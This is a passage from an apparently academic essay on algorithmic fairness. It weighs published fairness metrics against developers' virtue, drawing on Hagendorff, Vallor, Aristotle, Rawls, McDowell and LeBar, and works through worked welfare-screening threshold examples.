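People outside an organisation can hold it to an explicit criterion. Suppose two companies use screeners with a ratio of 75 per cent, one built by a careful developer and the other by a careless one. A rejected applicant can't tell which developer was careful, but she can calculate the ratio from four numbers for each company. Under the *Griggs* approach, both companies then have to justify their screeners. Similarly, ProPublica didn't need to know Northpointe's intentions, and Northpointe could answer from the same records. A developer's good character may well lead to a better screener, but it gives the applicant no comparable evidence and no standard to cite in court.

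The advantage of metrics depends on who chooses the criterion and who can see the data. Vendors that commission their own bias audits can pick a test they will pass and leave out whether the product works. The Pokémon theorem leaves room for undetected differences after any finite list of tests, so a pass is weaker evidence than a failure. A published threshold also gives people a reason to aim just above it, as the employer could by rejecting eight more white applicants. Someone with the authority to demand an explanation still has to examine how the result was produced.

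Public rules can be repealed, as the American agencies have shown, but repeal usually leaves a public record. Before its vote to end the workforce reports, the EEOC (2026) published the proposal in the Federal Register and announced a public hearing, so employers and workers could see what it planned to abolish and object. But if a developer stops checking how her model treats a minority, people outside the company may never find out.

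## The case for relying on developers' character

Audits and laws can enforce a criterion only after somebody has thought of it. Before a regulator sees a system, its developers have made many choices that no rule covers, such as which records to leave out, which odd result to look into and when to stop testing. Defenders of the virtue approach expect these choices to go better when developers care about fairness and can tell when it is at stake.

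The ethicist Thilo Hagendorff came to this view by comparing 21 AI ethics guidelines in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019). Seventeen covered fairness, and the most popular topics were those for which engineers already had technical remedies. Almost no guideline discussed care, help or social responsibility. Companies could also publish guidelines as public relations and break them without consequences. He cites an experiment in which a code of ethics made no difference to developers' decisions. He proposed adding an ethics of character to the rules.

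In *AI virtues*, an early draft of his framework, Hagendorff (2020) wants the field to "focus less on deontology", or ethics based on rules and duties. The published version, *A Virtue-Based Framework to Support Putting AI Ethics into Practice* (Hagendorff, 2022), presents virtues as a complement to principles. This milder claim is easier to defend, because evidence that ethics codes change little does not show that virtues change more.

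### Four virtues drawn from guidelines

Hagendorff began with the principles that recur in three surveys of guidelines, including his own, and looked for a short list of virtues that would cover them all. For each virtue and principle, he asked whether someone who had truly acquired the virtue would want, without outside pressure, to act in ways likely to satisfy the principle. Honesty covers transparency, for example, because an honest developer is inclined to admit mistakes and explain where her training data came from. He ended up with four basic virtues.

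| Virtue | What it leads a developer to do | Some of the principles it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Justice | Judge people without prejudice or favouritism | Fairness, non-discrimination, bias mitigation, diversity |
| Honesty | Disclose how a system works and admit errors | Transparency, openness, explainability |
| Responsibility | Feel answerable for what a system does | Accountability, legality, accuracy |
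| Care | Notice other people's needs and want to meet them | Safety, privacy, well-being, solidarity |

The test shows that four virtues are enough to cover the list, but other sets might do as well. A single broad virtue such as conscientiousness could probably cover most of the principles. The four virtues also share the guidelines' omissions. In his earlier survey, Hagendorff found only one guideline, the Montréal Declaration, that dealt with democratic control of AI, and none of his virtues specifically concerns giving the people affected a say. He acknowledges that African and South American countries are missing from the discussion behind the guidelines, so his list probably leans towards a Western perspective.

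He connects bias mitigation with the virtue of justice. He observes that AI ethics seems to give justice priority over every other value, but that people have implemented it mainly in mathematical terms, with little attention to practitioners' character. As a virtue, justice would motivate developers to build fair algorithms and also to use AI "only in those societal contexts where it is fair to apply them". This is a more demanding standard than any fairness metric, because a court cannot determine from an error rate whether it should be scoring defendants at all.

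Northpointe's analysts and ProPublica's reporters could all have been free of prejudice and favouritism and still have disagreed about COMPAS. That leaves open whether a just person can settle such a dispute without a prior standard. Developers with good motives may also lack the knowledge they need. A developer who sincerely wants to avoid discrimination might delete the nationality column from her data and wrongly believe that this is enough.

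### Prudence and fortitude

People often fail to act on values they sincerely hold. Psychologists use the term "bounded ethicality" for the mental and situational limits that cause this. Hagendorff therefore adds two second-order virtues, prudence and fortitude, to protect the other four. Prudence is his name for practical wisdom, but he uses it mostly to mean self-knowledge, the ability to recognise when one's own thinking is misleading. For Aristotle, practical wisdom also included identifying the right thing to do. Fortitude is the will to keep to one's ideals under pressure, including the courage to speak up.

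The table lists the failings that each virtue is meant to counter, with examples from bias mitigation.

| Failing | Virtue | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quick, intuitive thinking where a problem needs slow reasoning | Prudence | Accepting a toolkit's default metric |
| Implicit bias, or unintended associations with a group | Prudence | Finding the label "suspicious" more plausible for foreign names |
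| In-group favouritism | Prudence | Worrying more about errors that could affect one's own friends |
| Self-serving bias | Prudence | Blaming the data supplier for a disparity |
| A gap between values and actions | Prudence | Praising fairness but skipping the tests on small groups |
| Moral disengagement, or switching off one's conscience | Prudence | Saying "false positives" and forgetting the people investigated |
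| Situational forces such as stress, deadlines and money | Fortitude | Cutting short a pilot to meet a launch date |
| Peer influence | Fortitude | Staying silent because no colleague has objected |
| Obedience to authority | Fortitude | Leaving out a bad result at a manager's request |

Knowing about a bias may not be enough to overcome it. Patrick Forscher and colleagues (2019) combined 492 studies of ways to change people's implicit associations and found no evidence that changing the associations changed behaviour. Hagendorff thinks removing implicit bias would take a change in culture. In his view, a prudent developer can only accept that she is biased and that her bias affects how justly she acts.

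A prudent developer has a reason to use metrics. If she knows that she may find errors about foreigners more plausible than errors about her compatriots, she should not trust her impression that a model treats foreigners well. She should count the errors, and ideally ask someone else to count them too.

### What a just developer adds at each stage

A developer's first contribution may be to refuse. Hagendorff wants developers to consider declining tasks they think unethical, and he gives two examples of employee protest. Google withdrew from Project Maven, a military programme, after its employees protested, and Microsoft employees protested against the company's work for the American immigration authorities. He adds that fear for a company's reputation may matter as much as ethics in such cases. Both examples also involved many employees acting together, and a company can replace one engineer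 who refuses to build a risk score more easily than a whole team.

Once work begins, a developer may notice a problem that no metric was chosen to detect. Suppose a welfare office asks her to equalize the false positive rates of citizens and non-citizens. After doing so, she reads the files of 50 people whom the model wrongly flagged, although nobody has asked her to. Twenty of them have recently separated from a partner, though recently separated people submit only 5 per cent of all applications. The population register takes months to record a separation, so their forms seem to contradict it. Citizens and non-citizens separate equally often, so comparing their false positive rates could not have revealed the problem.

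She found the problem because she was curious and cared that 50 people had been investigated needlessly. The office can then add a comparison for recently separated applicants to its standard tests, so that the next developer will find the problem even if she is less attentive.

When training a model and setting its threshold, a just developer remembers what the target is for. If she can equalize two error rates only by levelling down, she will look for better data first, or tell the office that its target has started to do harm. Hagendorff deliberately leaves the technical methods to engineers. He argues that guidelines should at least point to the right methods, but that only virtue will motivate developers to use them. "Only" is too strong, because a legal duty or a customer's demand can also motivate developers, but usually only until they have met the stated requirement.

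Before release, a developer may have to resist pressure to ship. Hagendorff's examples are a developer who insists on a pilot when managers want to release a risky product quickly, and one who takes time to understand the training data despite an extreme deadline. Amsterdam's Smart Check shows how much a pilot can matter, because the city learned only from the pilot that the system's bias had reversed. But the city had planned that pilot and had the authority to stop the project afterwards, whereas a developer without such authority can insist on a pilot and still be overruled.

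### How organisations might cultivate virtue

In the Aristotelian tradition, people acquire virtues by practice, first imitating good examples and later learning to adjust to the details of a situation. Hagendorff therefore expects little from lectures on ethical principles, and cites research by Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust in which professors of ethics typically behaved no better than other academics. He also distrusts simple rewards and punishments. Employees may attend only to the behaviour being rewarded or punished, or decide that the penalty is worth accepting. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000), whom he cites, found that more parents collected their children late after Israeli day-care centres began fining them for it. Strict programmes can also make people resist in order to defend their freedom, so he recommends fitting ethics into existing routines and announcing new policies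 well before they take effect.

For individual developers, he suggests:

- teaching them about the virtues, and about practical ways to deal with problems such as unfairness
- making sure they can see that their actions have an effect
- inviting them to commit themselves publicly to particular ideals
- discussing real decisions and fictional scenarios with colleagues, with time set aside for reading and reflection

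For organisations, he recommends that managers set an example, since employees copy them. Companies should also build a caring culture, reduce stress and time pressure, welcome outside criticism and employ more women. *Atomist or holist*, an article on cooperation between disciplines in AI ethics, takes up his list of virtues and proposes that data science students write and criticise statements of a system's ethical impact. This would give them practice in observing carefully, assessing fairly and admitting a tool's limits.

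Hagendorff assembled these measures largely from research on business ethics and environmental behaviour, and he did not test them on AI developers. Some would help even if nobody's character changed. With two more weeks before launch, a developer of average conscientiousness will probably run tests she would otherwise have skipped. That makes the measures more attractive to an employer, but it also makes it harder to tell whether any improvement came from virtue.

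His recommendation to hire women is the most awkward. He bases it on reviews in which women were, on average, less tolerant of unethical conduct than men. His own definition of justice is hard to reconcile with preferring a woman for that reason, because the employer would be using a group average to predict an individual's behaviour. A better reason to want a varied team is that people with different experiences are likely to notice different problems.

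### Vallor's virtues and the loss of practice

The philosopher Shannon Vallor gives a broader account in *Technology and the Virtues* (2016). Her twelve "technomoral virtues" are honesty, self-control, humility, justice, courage, empathy, care, civility, flexibility, perspective, magnanimity and wisdom. Hagendorff starts from recent guidelines, whereas Vallor draws on three old traditions. *Designing a Future Worth Wanting* (2022) identifies these as Aristotelian, Confucian and Buddhist ethics and describes her aim as a foundation for a global morality. *Care ethics and the transformation of care* describes her virtues as a guide for the people and institutions that design, deploy and govern AI. Humility and perspective, which Hagendorff's list lacks, seem especially useful to developers whose models will be used to judge people with lives unlike their own.

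If virtue comes from practice, automation may gradually take away people's chances to develop it. Some philosophers, following Aristotle, argue that people learn to judge well by weighing the details of many cases, such as whom to hire or how severely to punish. Software increasingly makes these decisions, so the officials who used to make them get less practice. Even if every automated decision were fairer than the one it replaced, people would lose part of an ability they value for its own sake and need elsewhere in life.

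Barry Schwartz and Kenneth Sharpe tell a story that illustrates the worry. Lois Forer, a Pennsylvania judge, had to sentence a man who had lost his job, panicked about feeding his family and robbed a taxi driver with a toy gun. She gave him eleven months, less than the two-year minimum, and let him work during the day and return to jail at night. He served the sentence and found a new job. The prosecution appealed, and a higher court required the minimum sentence. Forer imposed it and then resigned. Sentencing rules had taken away her discretion, and a risk score that judges had to follow would do the same.

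People whom officials have treated unfairly can reasonably object to suffering worse decisions so that officials can stay in practice. The argument also rests on Aristotle's account of how judgment develops, not on measurements of officials before and after automation. But an organisation can easily preserve some practice. A welfare office could have caseworkers decide a random tenth of applications before they see the model's score. The caseworkers would keep exercising their judgment, and the office would have a continuous comparison between the model and its staff, which Amsterdam lacked during its pilot. Developers also need practice, because those who always accept a toolkit's corrections will have little experience to draw on when no correction is available.

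### Whether circumstances outweigh character

Virtue ethics assumes that people have fairly stable traits. Its situationist critics argue that behaviour depends much more on circumstances, and they rely on experiments that Hagendorff also cites. In Stanley Milgram's study of obedience (1963), 26 of 40 participants followed orders to give another person electric shocks up to the highest level, believing the shocks were real. John Darley and Daniel Batson (1973) sent 40 theology students past a man slumped in a doorway. Of the students who thought they had time to spare, 63 per cent offered help, compared with 10 per cent of those who thought they were late. Alice Isen and Paula Levin (1972) watched people leave a telephone booth as a stranger dropped some papers. Fourteen of the 16 who had just found a coin in the booth helped, compared with one of the 25 who had not.

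Later tests of this research have had mixed results. Jerry Burger (2009) repeated Milgram's procedure up to 150 volts, and 70 per cent of his participants were ready to continue, compared with 82.5 per cent in the original. Rod Bond and Peter Smith (1996) combined 133 studies modelled on Solomon Asch's experiments, which Hagendorff also cites, and confirmed that people tend to go along with a majority that is plainly wrong.

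Findings about slighter influences have proved much less reliable. Other researchers soon failed to reproduce the effect of the coin. Hagendorff cites a report that physical warmth makes people behave more warmly towards others, but Christopher Chabris and colleagues (2019) twice failed to reproduce it. He also writes that ethical decisions need mental energy, citing a study that found people more prone to dishonesty after exercising self-control. Martin Hagger and colleagues (2016) tested the underlying idea, that self-control can be depleted, in 23 laboratories and found almost no effect. Hagendorff's early draft also cited the Stanford prison experiment, although Thibault Le Texier had shown from its archives in 2019 that the organisers coached the guards. The published version omits the experiment.

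These failures weaken the most sweeping version of situationism, which holds that finding a coin or holding a warm cup can override a person's character. They also weaken part of Hagendorff's case, because he uses the same studies to show what prudence and fortitude must overcome. The best-supported situational influences are orders from superiors and group pressure, and developers face both at work.

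Hagendorff replies to situationists that the purpose of fortitude is to counter situational pressures, and that virtues like it can explain why some of Milgram's participants refused to continue. The refusals alone cannot establish this, because if refusing is the only evidence of fortitude, citing fortitude does not explain the refusal. Researchers would have to measure people's fortitude beforehand and check whether it predicts who refuses.

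He could give a better reply by drawing on his own advice to organisations. A meta-analysis he cites, by Jennifer Kish-Gephart and colleagues (2010), links unethical decisions at work to individual traits and to features of the issue and the workplace. A developer of ordinary courage may well report a disparity if her manager asks for bad news every week, but say nothing if the last person who reported one lost a promotion. So a company that relies on character also has to arrange its work so that developers don't need unusual courage to act well.

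### Responsibility spread over many hands

Even a team of conscientious people can produce an unfair system. Suppose caseworkers label old files as well as they can, an engineer trains an accurate model on the labels, a manager sets the threshold to match the number of investigators, and an official follows the model's flags because she assumes the engineer has tested them. Each of them acts reasonably, but together they may investigate one group far too often.

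Hagendorff grants that AI can cause harm that nobody intended, that a lack of virtue does not explain unforeseen consequences, and that it would be wrong to blame developers for every ethical problem with AI. But he warns that people in large groups easily stop feeling responsible. The virtue of responsibility is meant to prevent this by leading engineers to ask what officials will do with the system's flags, and officials to ask what the engineers have tested.

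In his earlier survey, Hagendorff reports a related proposal by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who would hold everyone who causes or helps cause a harm accountable for it. Floridi compares this to backpropagation, the procedure for training neural networks, which measures the error in a network's output and works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each connection contributed. Just as backpropagation needs a measured error to start from, people can share out responsibility for an unfair result only after someone has established that the result is unfair.

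People who feel responsible may also not know who should do what. Four conscientious people may each assume that one of the others is checking the error rates. An organisation can avoid this by giving the task to a named person, with the time to do it and the authority to delay a launch. This institutional rule works better if that person cares about the result.

### Virtue as public relations

Companies can advertise virtue more safely than an error rate, because customers cannot disprove a claim to virtue. Hagendorff made a similar complaint about guidelines, which he thought companies used to calm critics and persuade legislators that no new laws were needed. In his early draft on virtues, he counted it as an advantage that the public will quickly forgive mistakes by developers with a reputation for virtue, which could worry the same critics. The published version drops this point but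 still recommends virtue partly because it earns public trust.

Trust is valuable only if people give it to those who deserve it. Tim Loughran and colleagues (2009) studied American companies' annual reports and found that companies whose reports used more ethical language were more likely to face class-action lawsuits. Hagendorff cites this finding as an example of the gap between values and actions. He relies on prudence to recognise the gap, but a company that benefits from it has little reason to look for it.

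Another difficulty is that nobody has clear authority to decide which virtues developers need or who has them. Hagendorff raises this himself, and answers that he took his list from a worldwide discussion rather than from his own preferences. To critics who complain that virtues cannot be turned into precise rules, he replies that the foundations of every ethical theory are arbitrary. This does not answer the practical complaint, which is that people can check whether a precise rule was kept. A rejected applicant can check whether the company kept a rule on error rates, even if she does not care about the rule's foundations.

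The most convincing signs of virtue are acts that go against developers' own interests, such as publishing an unflattering test, delaying a launch or turning down a contract. Outsiders can observe these acts but cannot always tell whether the motive was conscience or fear of bad publicity. Hagendorff wants outside checks as well as good character. He says that ethics lacks the force of binding law, and in his 2019 survey he calls for independent audits and for bodies that handle complaints and compensate people harmed by AI systems. In his early draft, he adds that outside inspections and citizen participation can help where virtue fails.

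### Norms that professions already have

Mussgnug (2025), in *Technology as uncharted territory*, objects that AI ethicists keep inventing principles and virtues for fields that already have their own. Doctors, lawyers and bankers had professional standards long before they used software. Mussgnug counts Vallor's technomoral virtues among the approaches that overlook such standards. He recognises that Hagendorff writes specifically about the profession of AI development, but fears that a professional identity built around shared technical work could distance developers from the fields in which people use their systems.

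Mussgnug's argument starts from Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity. She observed that each social setting has norms about who may share which information, and that these norms often reflect long experience. Mussgnug extends the idea to best practices, standards of evidence and virtues. A new technology may break such a norm, but its makers should have to justify the breach.

One of his examples is poverty measurement, where researchers in international development have learned to check their measures, explain the value judgments behind them and state their limits. Developers who predict poverty from satellite images and mobile phone data often skip these steps. Studies have found that such predictions can underestimate extreme poverty, so aid may go to the wrong communities. A developer could avoid this kind of bias by following the field's existing standards, without any new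 virtue or fairness metric. Another example is mental health care, where clinicians rule out alternative conditions before settling on a diagnosis and consider how a patient's culture may affect her response to it, while a model that works from statistical correlations does neither.

Old norms can also be unjust. Lenders and employers discriminated for generations while following accepted practice, and people sometimes adopt a new system to break with the past. Mussgnug accepts this, and defends only a "measured conservatism" in which departures from established norms need reasons. His criticism is therefore compatible with a modest version of the virtue approach, in which a humble developer building a diagnostic tool would ask clinicians how they avoid misdiagnosis before she chose a metric. But developers would then need to learn about the field they are building for. Training in six general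 virtues will not teach them how clinicians reach a diagnosis or how economists check a measure of poverty, and without such knowledge they may not recognise the problems that their good character is supposed to help them notice.

### Virtues in the model itself

Some researchers want to give virtues to AI systems as well as to their makers, and *Virtues for AI* surveys which ones a system could possess. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, tested a version of this idea on Mistral 7B, a small language model they had first trained to be helpful but not safe. They wrote four "constitutions", or lists of principles, based on virtue ethics, duty, good consequences and obedience to humans. Another model used each constitution to criticise and rewrite answers to harmful requests, and the researchers trained copies of Mistral on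 the results. When the training examples covered many kinds of harm, the virtue version was the safest. When they covered only harassment, the version based on consequences did best, though all four were still far safer than the original model. The virtue version also agreed with statements about wanting to develop honesty, courage and compassion, but the original model had already tended to agree with them. The experiment shows that a written ethical outlook can affect behaviour beyond the cases used in training, but not that the model has a virtue, because the researchers measured only refusals of harmful requests and agreement with statements. They also did not test whether the model would distribute loans or investigations fairly between groups. The virtue constitution forbids favouritism but does not define it, so a developer who used such a model to screen applicants would still have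 to compare its errors across groups.

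## Whether the virtue of justice needs a prior standard of fairness

If a just character were enough to determine which errors a system should spread evenly, an organisation could hire just developers and let them choose the metric. Whether it could do so depends on whether the standards of justice come before the judgment of just people (the norm-prior account) or after it (the virtue-prior account). Interpreters have found both views in Aristotle.

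### Aristotle on fair shares

Aristotle distinguishes two kinds of justice in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. General justice is obedience to good laws, and it amounts to the whole of virtue in a person's dealings with others, because good laws require courage, temperance and the other virtues. Particular justice is one virtue among several and concerns fair shares of things such as money, honour and safety. Its opposite is overreaching, which includes wanting less than one's share of what is bad. To show that overreaching is a separate vice, Aristotle calls a man self-indulgent if he commits adultery from appetite and loses money by it, but unjust if he does it for profit.

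The shares in a just distribution must be proportional to people's merits. Suppose a city divides 90 coins between two free citizens, one twice as rich as the other. A supporter of oligarchy, who measures merit by wealth, gives them 60 and 30. A supporter of democracy, who measures it only by free status, gives them 45 each. Each division is proportional to merit as its supporter measures it. Aristotle observes that everyone wants distribution by merit but that people disagree about what merit is, and the formula does not resolve that disagreement.

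Aristotle also thinks that knowing how to distribute things justly is harder than knowing what is good for health. Anyone can learn that doctors use honey, wine and the knife, but it takes a doctor to know which patient needs them and when. The proportion suggests a standard that exists before anyone judges, while the comparison with medicine suggests that the standard is of little use without an expert. Mark LeBar, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on justice as a virtue, thinks Aristotle put norms first for particular justice and virtue first for the other virtues of character. LeBar would have preferred virtue first throughout.

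In *A Defense of Aristotelian Justice*, Jagannathan (2024) says that particular justice concerns the benefits and burdens of shared political life. Welfare investigations are one such burden, and a developer who sets a threshold helps to distribute them. But Aristotle meant the life that fellow citizens share, and Amsterdam compared citizens with foreigners. Jagannathan accepts that particular justice applies only weakly outside the political community, and looks to other virtues for a concern with all human beings. Such concern would hardly satisfy a non-Dutch applicant who lives under the same welfare rules as her neighbours and wants the burden to be shared equally.

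### Accounts that start from standards

The American philosopher John Rawls begins with principles for institutions and defines the just person by them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, fair principles are roughly those that people would agree on if they did not know their own place in society, and a just person has an effective desire to comply with them. The case for this order is that people who disagree about how to live still need terms of cooperation they can all accept, and such terms could hardly settle a dispute if they depended on one party's sense of justice.

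Bernard Williams reaches a similar view by criticising Aristotle, who treated overreaching as the motive that defines injustice. As Jagannathan explains the objection, a person can act unjustly without wanting anything in particular, because she places too little value on her relations with others. A developer who never compares groups because the question bores her may distribute investigations unfairly without coveting anything that belongs to the applicants. If unjust acts have no common motive, it is natural to think that what they share is an unfair distribution. People then need to be able to recognise an unfair distribution before they can say who is disposed to avoid one.

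An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry warned that virtue may lose the force it had in ancient thought if we start from norms. Some of that force remains, since a person still has to notice an injustice, care about it and act. But she needs a standard first, so she again faces the conflict between fairness metrics. Rawls's principles don't resolve it, because they concern basic liberties, opportunities and the position of the worst off. Deriving equal false positive rates or equally reliable flags from them would take much more argument.

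### Accounts that start from just people

Many moral theories start with an account of right conduct and then define virtue as a disposition towards it. McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, proposes starting with virtue instead and grasping right conduct "from the inside out". On his account, a kind person is reliably sensitive to what situations require, and he compares this sensitivity to perception. Sensitivity to feelings alone would sometimes mislead her, because what matters may be someone's right, even if respecting it will upset somebody else. She therefore can't be truly kind without also being fair. McDowell concludes that the virtues are aspects of a single sensitivity, and that nobody fully has one virtue without the others.

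David Wiggins tries to combine the two orders. In *Neo-aristotelian reflections on justice* (2004) he stages a dialogue between Aristotle and Rawls, and one of its topics is the tendency of liberal states to replace individuals' practical judgment with managerial procedures. A fairness metric is a good example of such a procedure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wiggins separates three senses of justice:

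- (A) outcomes in which each person gets what is due to her
- (B) a person's disposition to promote such outcomes
- (C) the condition of a political community that brings them about

In a welfare office, justice could refer to a fair pattern of investigations, the fairness of the people who design and run the system, or the laws and appeal procedures around them. Wiggins gives just outcomes logical priority over the disposition to be just, but he also holds that only someone with the disposition can understand what just outcomes require, and that an outcome is not just unless people with the disposition would recognise it as just. The encyclopedia describes his reasoning as hard to follow and suggests that the priority may be purely formal. Similarly, people with a good sense of humour laugh at what is funny, so in a sense the funny comes first, but nobody can say what is funny without relying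 on people who have that sense.

LeBar himself more plainly puts virtue first. In *The virtue of justice revisited*, he objects to deriving a person's duties from the justice of institutions, because it may give her the wrong reason to treat others well. His example is John Locke, who held that people must not harm one another because they are all God's property. On that explanation, an assailant primarily wrongs God, when surely he wrongs the person he attacks. LeBar fears that Rawls makes a similar mistake by starting with institutions, since a citizen would then treat her neighbour fairly in order to sustain a just system. LeBar would start with how just people treat one another and then ask which institutions allow it.

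This is a good objection to putting institutions first, but it doesn't refute other accounts that put norms before virtue. A standard can itself require an official to spare applicants needless investigations because she owes it to them. LeBar also presents the conflict with Rawls only as a risk that needs more work.

In *Just People* (2025), LeBar describes just people as recognising that everyone has equal authority to place others under obligations. He admits in *Mark LeBar's "Just People"* (Zeringue, 2025), a short post about the book, that if there is no standard beyond the judgments of virtuous people, and virtuous people are rare, there may seem to be little hope for justice. He answers that the judgment of the few still counts, since in a society where almost nobody objected to slavery, the few just people would have been right and the rest wrong. That may be so, but somebody living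 there would have had to work out who the just people were, and the majority would have pointed her to the wrong ones.

### Two just developers

Suppose a city asks two developers, Hanna and Joris, to choose how its model flags welfare applications. Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, and 500 applications in Group A and 200 in Group B contain an error. Neither developer belongs to either group or gains anything from the choice, and both have spoken to applicants. Hanna keeps the original system, in which flags are equally reliable for both groups. Joris raises Group A's threshold until the groups' false positive rates are equal.

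| | Hanna: A, B | Joris: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications flagged | 500, 200 | 275, 200 |
| Needless investigations | 100, 40 | 25, 40 |
| Errors missed | 100, 40 | 250, 40 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80%, 80% | 91%, 80% |
| False positive rate | 20%, 5% | 5%, 5% |

Joris argues that people who filled in their forms correctly should face the same risk of a home visit in either group. Hanna replies that two-thirds of the 225 people he no longer flags did make an error, and that the city may now investigate someone in Group B on evidence it would consider too weak in Group A. Both pass Aristotle's test. Across the two groups, Hanna's flags are in the ratio 5 to 2, the same as applications with errors, and Joris's needless investigations are in the ratio 5 to 8, the same as correct applications. Like the oligarch and the democrat, they disagree about what the shares should be proportional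 to.

It is hard to call either of them unjust. Aristotle says that a distributor who knowingly judges unjustly wants an excessive share of gratitude or revenge, and neither of them does. He also says that someone who judges in ignorance doesn't act unjustly in the legal sense, though the judgment may still be unjust in another sense. Hanna's innocence therefore doesn't prove that her distribution is fair, and an applicant in Group A could accept that she is a just person and still complain about the result.

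Borçin's *On the Adequacy of Action Guidance in Virtue Ethics* defends the principle that an act is right if and only if a virtuous person would characteristically do it. The corresponding principle is that an act is wrong if and only if a vicious person would characteristically do it, so some acts may be neither right nor wrong. If Hanna and Joris are both virtuous and acting in character, both choices are right. This is a reasonable assessment of the developers, but the city still has to set one threshold.

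Because both are virtuous, they agree on some things. Neither would choose a metric because it makes the city look good, hide the figures in the table, or equalize the rates by investigating 120 more people in Group B who had done nothing wrong. Both would look for better data on Group A, but even then they disagree.

A defender of the norm-prior account will say the developers lack a standard. The moral arguments for each metric might supply one, such as equal care for people in both groups, but the developers would have to accept it as a premise, and their good character does not establish it. On a virtue-prior account, one of the developers may be missing something. McDowell holds that a virtuous person sees some considerations as silencing others, rather than simply weighing them all against each other. If the home visits are frightening and the missed errors come to a few euros each,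 perhaps a fully just person would not count the euros at all.

That could well settle the case. But if Hanna looks at the same facts and still thinks the missed errors matter, an outsider cannot show which of them is right. The outcome is also unpredictable. If Hanna retires and Joris takes over, the false positive rate in Group A falls from 20 to 5 per cent, although the law, the data and the applicants have not changed. People investigated needlessly in Hanna's last month could fairly object that their treatment depended on who held the job.

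### Hagendorff's virtues and the principles they serve

Hagendorff does not say which order he prefers, but his method is easiest to understand as norm-prior. He tested each virtue by whether it would lead people to satisfy the principles in existing guidelines, so the principles define success and the virtues make it more likely. He also describes principles and virtues as different means to the same objective.

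On a virtue-prior account, by contrast, a principle of fairness would be justified because just people accept it, and they could revise it. Hagendorff comes closer to this view when he counts it as a strength of virtue ethics that it does not define right and wrong universally. But he does not explain how a just developer would choose between two conflicting principles. If his list is norm-prior, Hanna and Joris can both have all six of his virtues, and the guidelines that call for "fairness" must still specify which kind.

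### What no code can capture

Virtue ethicists reply to the demand for a prior standard by arguing that moral knowledge can't be codified. McDowell argues that however carefully someone drew up rules for her own moral outlook, she would meet cases in which applying them mechanically struck her as wrong, and not necessarily because she had changed her mind. Aristotle thought the same about law, because laws have to be general even where no general statement is always correct. His remedy is equity, which means deciding as the legislator would have if he had known of the case. He compares it to a lead ruler that bent to the shape of the stone, which builders used for Lesbian mouldings.

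Equity presupposes a law to correct, though. A welfare office that followed Aristotle would have a rule about error rates for the usual case and let an official depart from it, preferably with written reasons, when it gave the wrong result. But a rule can seem wrong to an official and still be sound, and many fair rules will seem wrong to a prejudiced official.

McDowell adds an argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein that even simple rules do not apply themselves. Wittgenstein imagines someone who follows the instruction to add 2 correctly as far as 1,000 and then writes 1,004 and 1,008. His earlier answers fit the usual understanding of the instruction, but no finite stretch of past behaviour proves that he shared it. Two auditors counting needless investigations could likewise agree on a thousand files and then disagree about a form with a trivial mistake that changed nothing. But they can identify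 that file, decide how to count such cases and record the decision for the next audit, whereas Hanna and Joris already agree about every file.

Another objection is that "do what is just" is empty advice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* answers that rules containing the names of virtues and vices, which it calls v-rules, guide action in some detail, and that the vocabulary of vice is especially rich. For example, a developer who accepts a toolkit's default metric without thinking is lazy, and one who picks the metric that will help sales is mercenary. Knowing these words would help a developer avoid many bad choices. They are less useful to Hanna and Joris, who are both trying to do what is just and have already avoided all of these vices.

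The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that rule-based theories also run into conflicts, and that people need practical wisdom to apply any rule correctly. Many philosophers who favour rules no longer hope for a code that even a person without virtue could apply. Anyone who has worked with fairness metrics should agree that this wisdom is needed, since somebody has to question the labels and decide which groups to compare. But this argument supports using judgment along with criteria, not using judgment alone.

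### Dividing the work between virtue and criteria

Virtue cannot replace fairness criteria, whether standards or just people come first. If standards come first, a just developer needs one to respond to. If just people come first, she may not need one herself, but the people she judges do. LeBar's own account gives her a reason to provide one, because applicants with equal authority to hold her accountable need a standard to hold her to. A published error rate can serve this purpose in a way her conscience can't. The remaining question is which part of the work to leave to virtue.

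The most modest answer is that virtue supplies the motive for following a standard set by a legislature or city council. A just developer keeps to the standard when nobody is checking and reports when it starts to do harm. This explains why character matters even if the standard comes before the virtue, but not which standard the council should adopt. How much the motive matters also depends on how good the checks are. Borçin discusses a man who rescues a drowning child only to impress the child's mother. He does what he ought to do, and the child is just as safe, although he deserves no praise. Likewise, applicants gain as much from a developer who equalizes error rates to win a promotion as from a just one, as long as someone is measuring the rates.

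A motive of this kind can itself lead a developer to use criteria. Borçin also discusses the philosopher Robert Johnson's example of a habitual liar who writes down all his lies on his therapist's advice. The liar ought to do this even though an honest person would not need to. A prudent developer who counts errors because she distrusts her own impressions is in the same position, even if a perfectly just developer would not need to count them.

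A bolder view is that a developer's virtue can determine which metric to use. This fits how the right metric seems to vary with what a flag does to people, which a developer who knows the setting may see sooner than a distant regulator. The view can justify a choice as thoughtful and honest, but it can't give Joris any authority over Hanna, or give an applicant a reason to accept his choice over hers. LeBar suggests a way to fill this gap with an example of apple trees growing between two houses. A just person doesn't take her neighbour's things, but only the law can determine whether the apples are her neighbour's. She already has a reason to respect property, and the law makes it definite. If Hanna's and Joris's choices are both just, the city can publicly adopt one, and justice then gives both developers a reason to follow it.

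Virtue can also lead a developer to oppose deploying a system, a decision that error rates cannot guide. She may recognise that a project is cruel or demeaning before anyone has written a rule against it. Words for vices are most useful here, because people can often agree that a practice is callous without agreeing on exact shares. But a manager who does not share her perception will give little weight to a refusal based on it alone, so she will have to explain what is wrong with the project in terms that other people can assess. If the city goes ahead anyway, perhaps with good reason, whoever takes over the work still has to set the threshold.

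## Experiments on what changes developers' behaviour

If character is to motivate developers to keep to a standard of fairness, organisations need some way to strengthen it or at least appeal to it. Researchers have tested codes of ethics, reminders, moral narratives and fairness tools on programmers, usually assigning the programmers to groups at random. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in skill and character, so a clear difference in their later behaviour probably comes from the intervention. The three main experiments measured different outcomes: what programmers said they would do in a dilemma, how biased their finished models were, and how strongly they intended to correct bias.

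### A code of ethics

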